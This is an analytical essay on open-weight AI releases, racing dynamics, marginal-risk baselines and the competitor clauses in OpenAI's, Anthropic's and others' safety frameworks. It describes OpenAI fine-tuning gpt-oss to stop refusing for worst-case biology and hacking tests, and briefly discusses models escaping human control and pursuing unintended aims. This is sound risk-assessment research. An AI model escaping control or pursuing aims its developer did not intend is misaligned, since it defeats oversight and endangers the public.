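Bostrom (2017) considered most of these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, years before the current argument about open weights. He used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly, so his conclusions apply only roughly to a company that publishes weights and little else.

Like Taylor, Bostrom thought a general rule requiring openness might reduce research spending, because companies would lose the monopoly profits that pay for it. But he listed reasons they would keep funding research. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor still gets a head start. A company can give software away and sell technical support for it. Doing original research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them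 publish.

He thought a single developer that chose openness for altruistic reasons would probably speed up progress, at least in basic research. This isn't certain, because in some economic models free inventions drive out more commercial research than they replace.

Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, and worried more about how close the race would become. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them will be near the front when someone builds a superintelligent AI. If making such a system controllable takes another six months once everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first. In a tight race, a developer who took the time would lose the lead to somebody less careful. Likewise, if a safe system runs a hundred times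 slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

The number of competitors matters too, since it takes only one to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each independently had a 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be 41% with five competitors and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in a closer race, because it would make a small group less likely to seize control of the future. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom was less sure that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs might not leave humans any better off. He favoured partial openness, in which developers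 share safety techniques, publish their goals and let outsiders help supervise their projects.

His argument about pausing doesn't depend on open releases making anyone work faster. Even if Taylor is right that a free model discourages the leader from investing, the leader could still lose the six months it needs.

### Learning from the leader's answers

A company can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require the strong model's weights, so anyone with access to a closed model can copy it in this limited sense. If the company then publishes its own model, anyone can download for free some of the capabilities that the closed developer paid to develop.

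It is unclear how much open models owe to distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests, but a British government institute found it far behind them at cyberattacks, and it was also much weaker at mathematics. The Decoder, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), suggested that these gaps could be a sign of distillation. They could equally mean that Moonshot concentrated on other skills. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation because of their timing and the limits of the technique, while others find evidence for them. If they are true, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

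Distillation would strengthen Taylor's argument, because a company's upgrade would also improve the free models it competes with. In the example above, suppose the open model stays at 2 if the company does nothing, but reaches 6 after day 5 if the company releases its upgrade and others copy it. The upgrade now earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, only 10 more than doing nothing. The company could try to protect that return by restricting access to its best model, or by releasing the next one before the copies arrive.

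Distillation also affects what would happen if the leaders stopped. A developer that distils has less to learn once the strongest models stop improving, so the more open developers depend on distillation, the less a pausing leader needs to fear being overtaken by them. The leader has more reason to worry if open developers can make progress without it. The claim that Chinese labs merely copy American ones is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that America can't slow down because China would race ahead.

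Funding is also uncertain. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the computers that train a model. Artzi thinks the Chinese government probably supports its open-model developers as industrial policy, although outsiders can't tell how much. A subsidised developer could keep publishing models that never earn back their cost.

### Spending after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

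On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. A week later DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, as *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts. Investors reasoned much as Taylor did. If a company could train a leading model cheaply, developers would need fewer chips, and the enormous spending others had planned might never pay off.

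Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon still increased their capital spending. Together they spent $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). By April 2026 they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

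Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Gordon reports that many people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this close to the best American ones was still six months away. Technology shares fell sharply the next day, but TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* (2026) points to other causes, including poor results from Netflix, the war in Iran and worries about interest rates.

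*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the two episodes and finds that K3 did most damage to rival AI labs without other strong businesses. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, lost 35% of its value. Alibaba and Tencent, which publish open models but earn their money elsewhere, had no significant losses. An open release may therefore threaten other open developers before it threatens the closed leaders.

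Within two weeks, Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion and Alphabet raised its own to at least $195 billion, NDTV Profit reported in *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* (2026). The four companies' total reached $745 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 金融界.

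These figures count against the prediction that strong open models would make the giants spend less. They don't show that open models made the giants spend more, because demand for cloud computing was growing quickly anyway. They are also a poor test of Taylor's model, because Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to people who run open models as well as closed ones, and so can profit from a popular free model.

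Bond markets give less direct evidence. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones. One possible reason is that firms borrow more to invest after an open release, which would fit a faster race. Björkegren gives several others, including that the two kinds of release happened to coincide with different economic news.

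### Prices and release dates

Prices moved in the direction that Taylor's model predicts. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after the K3 announcement, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. It left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged until August. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to its models becoming cheaper to run. It credits Sol with cutting the cost of serving the model by 20% and making text generation over 15% more efficient. Together those gains would reduce costs by roughly 30%, well short of Luna's 80% price cut, though OpenAI also mentions years of other improvements.

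Competition from open models probably explains some of the rest. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. But K3 can't have started the price war, which was already under way. DeepSeek had released V4 in April, and Hindustan Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts, partly because it expected Anthropic to make them too.

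OpenAI and Anthropic kept undercutting each other into the autumn. In data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, the cost per token (a fragment of text) had fallen to 43% of its April level by October, but customers' total spending had risen. Meanwhile, some Chinese prices went up. K3's output cost over 3.5 times as much as its predecessor's, and ByteDance's capital spending for 2026 could reach $70 billion, according to *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. At least some of the developers trying to catch up were investing more.

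Release dates are harder to interpret. A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases", a direct admission of racing. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away, so R1 is very unlikely to have moved that date by much.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Moonshot announced K3. A company can't train a model like that in eight days, though it might bring a launch forward. Woolf's timeline also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic announced new models within four days of each other in June, before K3, and on the same day in September, so rivalry between these two closed developers could explain the pace on its own. We can't tell whether K3 sped up any launch without knowing the dates companies had planned before they saw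 it, which they don't publish.

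## How does one release lower the bar for the next?

An open release can change how much risk rivals consider acceptable, even if none of them works any faster. A developer that would not publish a model in January may publish it in June, once a similar model is available and its own seems to add little risk. This requires one developer to release first and the others to start judging their models by comparison with that release.

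### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose ten developers have each trained a similar model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each makes its own assessment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe to publish. As with Bostrom's competitors who might each skip safeguards, the small chances add up, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten publishes. With N developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is

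1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when nobody is careless or selfish. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world, but each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. The average estimate may be about right, but the action happens if even the most optimistic person thinks it is worthwhile. Even if an action is bad enough that only about one person in six would mistake it for a good one, a group of four has about an even chance of including someone who takes it.

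One historical example of the unilateralist's curse is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with rabbits and published model weights.

People who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that your decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. If nobody else would, the others have probably seen reasons against it, which is a reason to trust your own favourable impression less. Suppose 15 people can each publish something harmful, and each has a 75% chance of recognising that it is harmful. By the post's formulas, somebody publishes 99% of the time if they all act on their first impression, about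 43% of the time if they all allow for the others' judgement, and under 2% of the time if they take a majority vote. The post notes that this caution also means that sometimes nobody publishes something good.

AI developers differ from the people in these models in at least two ways. Their errors are not independent, because they read the same research and use many of the same tests, so ten developers give fewer than ten separate chances of a mistake. But they also earn money and prestige from releases, which probably makes each of them more likely to err on the side of publishing.

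As an objection to their own advice, Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A developer that publishes against everyone else's advice may likewise be right.

The curse by itself explains only a single bad release. In the example of the ten developers, those who held back still think that publishing was a mistake. But a model like this is now public, so each faces the easier question of whether a second one would make things worse. If it decides on that basis, the most optimistic developer has in effect set the standard for others who never shared its optimism.

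### Why developers measure added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. Many earlier warnings about open models left out this comparison. For example, if a model explains how a pathogen spreads, the marginal risk depends on whether a search engine would have given the same explanation.

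A full assessment has six steps, according to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening:

1. Specify the threat, including who might do what.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of how much the open model adds.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
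6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk, and they often disagreed because they covered different steps of a risk assessment. The review reflected the evidence in early 2024, when Llama 2 was one of the leading open models. The researchers expected their conclusions to change as models and defences improved, and they did not imply that later models would add little risk.

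Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how often a model would cause one, but researchers can give two models the same test and compare the scores. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the approach generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

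Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones, so the standard gets stricter as trains and signals get safer. The worry about AI is that developers will instead compare their models with the riskiest ones available. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

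### Fixed and moving baselines

The definition of marginal risk doesn't specify what to compare a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. It stays fixed when new models are released. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it changes whenever somebody releases a riskier one.

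The difference was small when there were few strong models, but it grows with every release. Suppose that a developer may publish a model only if it adds no more than 2 points of risk, and that each new model is 1.5 points riskier than the last.

| Release | Total risk if published | Added risk, fixed baseline | Added risk, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.5: allowed | 1.5: allowed |
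| 2nd | 3 | 3: blocked | 1.5: allowed |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 4.5: blocked | 1.5: allowed |
| 10th | 15 | 15: blocked | 1.5: allowed |

With the fixed baseline, the second release fails and the total stays at 1.5. With the moving baseline, all ten releases comply with the rule and the total reaches 15. A single model that added all 15 points would have failed under either baseline.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this gradual build-up "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). But it also says that a developer that sticks to a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals, and may be unable to sustain the policy without rules for the whole industry. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes less informative over time.

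A fixed baseline can also block harmless releases. Suppose a careless developer publishes a model that scores 3 points above the baseline, and a second developer has an equally capable one. The second model would give criminals nothing they couldn't already download, so its marginal risk against the moving baseline is about zero. Against the fixed baseline it still scores 3, so the developer can't publish it, even if it is cheaper to run or easier for researchers to study.

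Developers could use both baselines, with a limit on each step and a ceiling on the total. If the ceiling were 5 points in the example above, three releases would pass and the fourth would fail. But if a rival ignored the ceiling and published a model at 6, the others would again have to decide whether staying below 5 achieved anything. Some companies' policies let them relax their safeguards in such a case.

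The ICML paper reviewed these policies and found that companies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that companies specify their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Attackers can change an open model after downloading it, but most developers had only tested such models as released, by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to account for such changes before the release. Its researchers made private versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers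 were imitating an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss could reach the level that its safety framework calls "High". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results in biology were mixed:

| Biology test | Expert score | Result |
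|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | The altered model scored higher. The version for release refused and scored 0 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% (experts' most common answers) | All models scored lower |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | All models scored lower |
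| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored lower |

The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it scored a point higher. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The altered versions also did worse than o3 at hacking, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

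OpenAI also investigated whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the models for OpenAI, found that the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher on average. Partway through the process, OpenAI added two newly released models to the comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer represented a significant advance. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same model would have looked somewhat riskier.

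The comparison was otherwise biased against gpt-oss. OpenAI did not train the other open models to be more dangerous or give them web browsing in its own tests, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI also had three outside experts or groups review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

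Wallace and colleagues write that the findings, from both the test against the High threshold and the comparison with other open models, "contributed to our decision to release the model". The gpt-oss release therefore shows a leading developer treating rivals' releases as a reason to think its own was acceptable, though it is not an example of a developer publishing a model it considered too dangerous because others had done so. It isn't clear what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had stayed below High but been far ahead of every other open model.

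A comparison between models can also hide how capable all of them have become. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts on one of the biology tests. If other models are already close to a dangerous level, a new open model can be close to it too and still add little to what is available.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond without any single one standing out, so they say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also think even small open models may reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

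### Is "others have done it already" an excuse?

David Krueger, a professor at Mila, regards marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would be no more acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. Companies that measure themselves against each other also make it seem normal to accept a total risk they should be working together to avoid.

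Williams and colleagues make a similar point with a legal example. A worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable.

Krueger also has practical objections. A developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps while moving just as fast overall. And a separate limit on each company lets total risk rise faster when there are more companies. If ten companies each add 1% a month, total risk rises by about 10% a month.

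Krueger also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk must be a sizeable share of the total. This is not always true. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds just 3 percentage points. Krueger accepted this correction, but noted that his argument works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third adds almost a full percentage point.

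Defenders of the marginal risk standard reply that refusing to publish what already exists protects nobody. If a terrorist can already download one capable model, a second that is no better makes little difference to them, but withholding it deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Krueger's laboratory analogy fits this case poorly, because a second careless laboratory adds another chance of a leak.

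Whether the reply works depends on how people misuse models. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, and these apply fairly well to open releases. Criminals must know about the riskier model that already exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths.

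The reply is weaker still for loss of control. A criminal may need only one good model, but every additional system that could escape human control adds another chance of an escape. Williams and colleagues write that if one such model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could double the probability. The increase would be smaller if the two models shared a flaw that made them fail in the same circumstances. Still, evidence that a model adds little to the risk of misuse doesn't establish that it adds little to the risk of losing control.

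### What would show that risk is accumulating

To find out whether risk is building up, researchers would have to compare each new open model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessors. Every few months, they could take the best open model, alter it as OpenAI altered gpt-oss, and give it the same unpublished tests. If scores kept rising while every developer reported no significant advance, the table of ten releases would fairly describe what was happening. Flat scores would mean that most releases were adding only another version of what people already had.

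The gpt-oss tests are a small part of such a record. The altered gpt-oss was generally ahead of R1-0528, but by the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, two other developers had published models competitive with the altered version. No open model was consistently the best. Open models had improved noticeably within a few months, and no single company was clearly responsible.

Higher scores would not prove that the world had become more dangerous, because most of these tests use harmless laboratory problems as a stand-in for weapons work, and defences may improve as well. Better evidence would come from trials in which novices attempt a safe version of a dangerous task, some with current open models and others with only the tools available in 2023. Records of real attacks that identify the model used would also help. Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish, and the 2023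 baseline will get harder to recreate as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software. There is also no agreed risk threshold to measure against, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set one specifically for open-weight models.

Released models could become steadily more dangerous because AI is improving, even if developers don't lower their standards. To show that one release lowered the bar for another, researchers would need evidence of how developers made their decisions. The most convincing case would be one where a developer set a fixed threshold, found that its model failed it, and published the model anyway because a rival's was already available.

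## What do developers say they will do if a rival releases first?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Several developers say in theirs that they may relax their own safeguards if a rival is less careful, which bears directly on the idea that one release lowers the bar for the next.

### OpenAI's four conditions

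The rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from the second version, published in April 2025. The framework covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one rated Critical could create new routes. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards on a High model before release and on a Critical model during development.

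OpenAI may relax these requirements if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must meet four conditions, which the company also listed in a blog post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed in this way.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
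3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI says the fourth condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. If every developer followed it, they could not push each other's safeguards lower, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker rival to justify lowering them. But a developer that ignores the condition can lower the limit for everyone else. If a careless rival's safeguards blocked 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI would still meet the fourth condition after dropping to 25%, and only the third condition would rule that out.

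An open-weight rival is the extreme case, because almost any closed service would be more protective. OpenAI could also confirm the danger fairly easily by downloading the model and testing it. The third condition is therefore nearly the only real constraint, and OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk. A group of its own safety leaders advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and its executives make the final decision.

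Rivals' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the safety group judges whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect their models. OpenAI doesn't apply the four conditions to this step, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

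OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. To decide whether a model is High in biology, it asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. To decide how strong the safeguards must be, it also looks at what rivals have done since. A rival's release can therefore change how carefully OpenAI has to guard a model, but not whether the model is rated High.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the promise of public disclosure. Its author did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, when it might otherwise be tempted to pretend they were fine.

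The April 2025 framework still seems to be in force, so its competitor clause presumably still applies. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and said it would keep using the older framework alongside it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the older framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a way to codify new rules for training. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was still rating new models under its safety framework. No third version appears to have come out by early December.

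### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic has had a rule about careless rivals since its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and has loosened it twice.

| Version | What Anthropic may do if others are less careful |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
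| 3.0 (February 2026) | Treat the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone |

The emergency in the first version of Anthropic's policy was narrowly defined. Williams and colleagues quote its example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and more AI would help prevent it. The 2024 version replaced this with a situation that could easily arise in ordinary competition. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

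Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, describes the company's old policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. That overstates how firm the old policy was, since it had included an exception for careless rivals since 2024. Version 3 changed the default. Previously, Anthropic had to keep its strictest safeguards unless a rival's bad conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Now it commits to following its industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

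Anthropic lists its own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry. The two are nearly the same for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections whatever other developers do. The protections include automatic filters for dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, and measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic expects these protections to meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

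Anthropic's recommendations for all developers diverge from its own commitments as models become more dangerous. If a model could replace the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team couldn't reliably defeat its safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its current protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. If AI could automate AI research, the recommended standard would include controls that even the company's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, monitor all its important AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review.

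GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of the current recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Williams and colleagues also work.) Anthropic has added a public roadmap of safety goals, against which it will grade itself, but says these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because of a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments with competitors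 "blazing ahead".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He says many people who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution among the leading developers, so its retreat could give others an excuse to retreat too, even if it never releases a dangerous model.

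In stag hunt terms, Anthropic has gone from promising to be careful to promising to be careful if others are. That is a reasonable strategy when developers can see what their rivals are doing, and it gives careless rivals a reason to improve. When developers can't see this, each may wait for another to be careful first. A careless company could also use Anthropic's argument, because any developer that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can say that a pause would leave the world in worse hands, and most developers probably believe that about themselves.

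Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It changed its rules because of what it expected rivals to do, without pointing to any particular release. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's commitments, but much weaker evidence about open releases, since Anthropic's argument applies equally to careless developers of closed models.

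### Rules at other companies

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took account of competitors' models in some way, though not always explicitly. Here is how the others compared at that time:

| Developer | Role of other developers' models |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may reduce the security around a model if public models with weaker security can do much the same |
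| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It measures what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |
| xAI | It has a framework, but is not among the six |
| Shanghai AI Lab | It has a framework, but is not among the six |

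Meta's rule gives rivals the most influence, because a rival's release can affect whether Meta's model counts as dangerous at all. OpenAI's clause applies to a model that the company has already judged dangerous. If Meta's rule is taken literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would count as dangerous, because a terrorist who could use either wouldn't need any particular one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

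Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, contained nothing about competitors. In February 2025 the company added a sentence saying that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept a statement that certain safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them. The company also allows itself to lower security if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

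Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese developer among the thirteen. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, were not on the list. So as of October 2025, the companies whose releases seem most likely to trigger an American developer's clause had not published comparable rules.

### GovAI's case for and against these clauses

Williams and colleagues explain why a company would want such a clause. Its safeguards may make little difference once a similar model is available without them, and they take time and money that a less careful rival saves. No framework openly states this commercial reason. Safeguards can also be a commercial advantage, since a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff.

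They mainly worry that companies will use the clauses mistakenly. To use one properly, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as it appears, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own won't add to the total risk. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company has to rely partly on public claims, which may be exaggerated, and the rival may keep its safeguards secret. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to believe that the conditions for lowering its safeguards have been met.

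Open weights make the first two questions easier to answer, because anybody can test the model, but they don't help much with the third. Some criminals who wouldn't bother to run a large open model might use a popular closed service if it dropped its safeguards. Accidents are also a problem, because they depend on how many people use a model. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second with the same fault harms additional people. A rival's open release is therefore a poor reason to weaken safeguards on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

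Even accurate judgements could lower standards across the industry, either gradually through risk creep or all at once if one careless developer gives several others grounds to lower their safeguards. A company that removes a safeguard to keep up with a rival could also expose itself to lawsuits. Introducing the safeguard showed that it knew about the risk, so it would have trouble calling the harm unforeseeable.

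The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards. Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody treat such comparisons as an industry standard without much more analysis and public discussion. They left specific remedies for companies and governments to later briefs.

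### No public use of a clause so far

No developer appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not arisen, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced an adjustment. OpenAI took rivals' open models into account when it released gpt-oss, but it did not need the clause because it had concluded that gpt-oss was below High.

OpenAI tightened its requirements during 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter checks that slow its releases, and mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed common limits for all leading developers at the end of November, partly because pausing on its own had hurt it. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that caution hurts whichever developer goes first. Anthropic responded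 by making some of its commitments conditional, while OpenAI became stricter and asked others to join it.

The lack of public cases is most informative about OpenAI, which has promised to announce any use of its clause. It is little evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because their ordinary assessments compare a model with what is already available. A rival's release could therefore change the result without the company invoking a clause.

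### Departures from the frameworks

A company can also depart from its framework even when no clause allows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before such models are used at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project said OpenAI had gone ahead without them.

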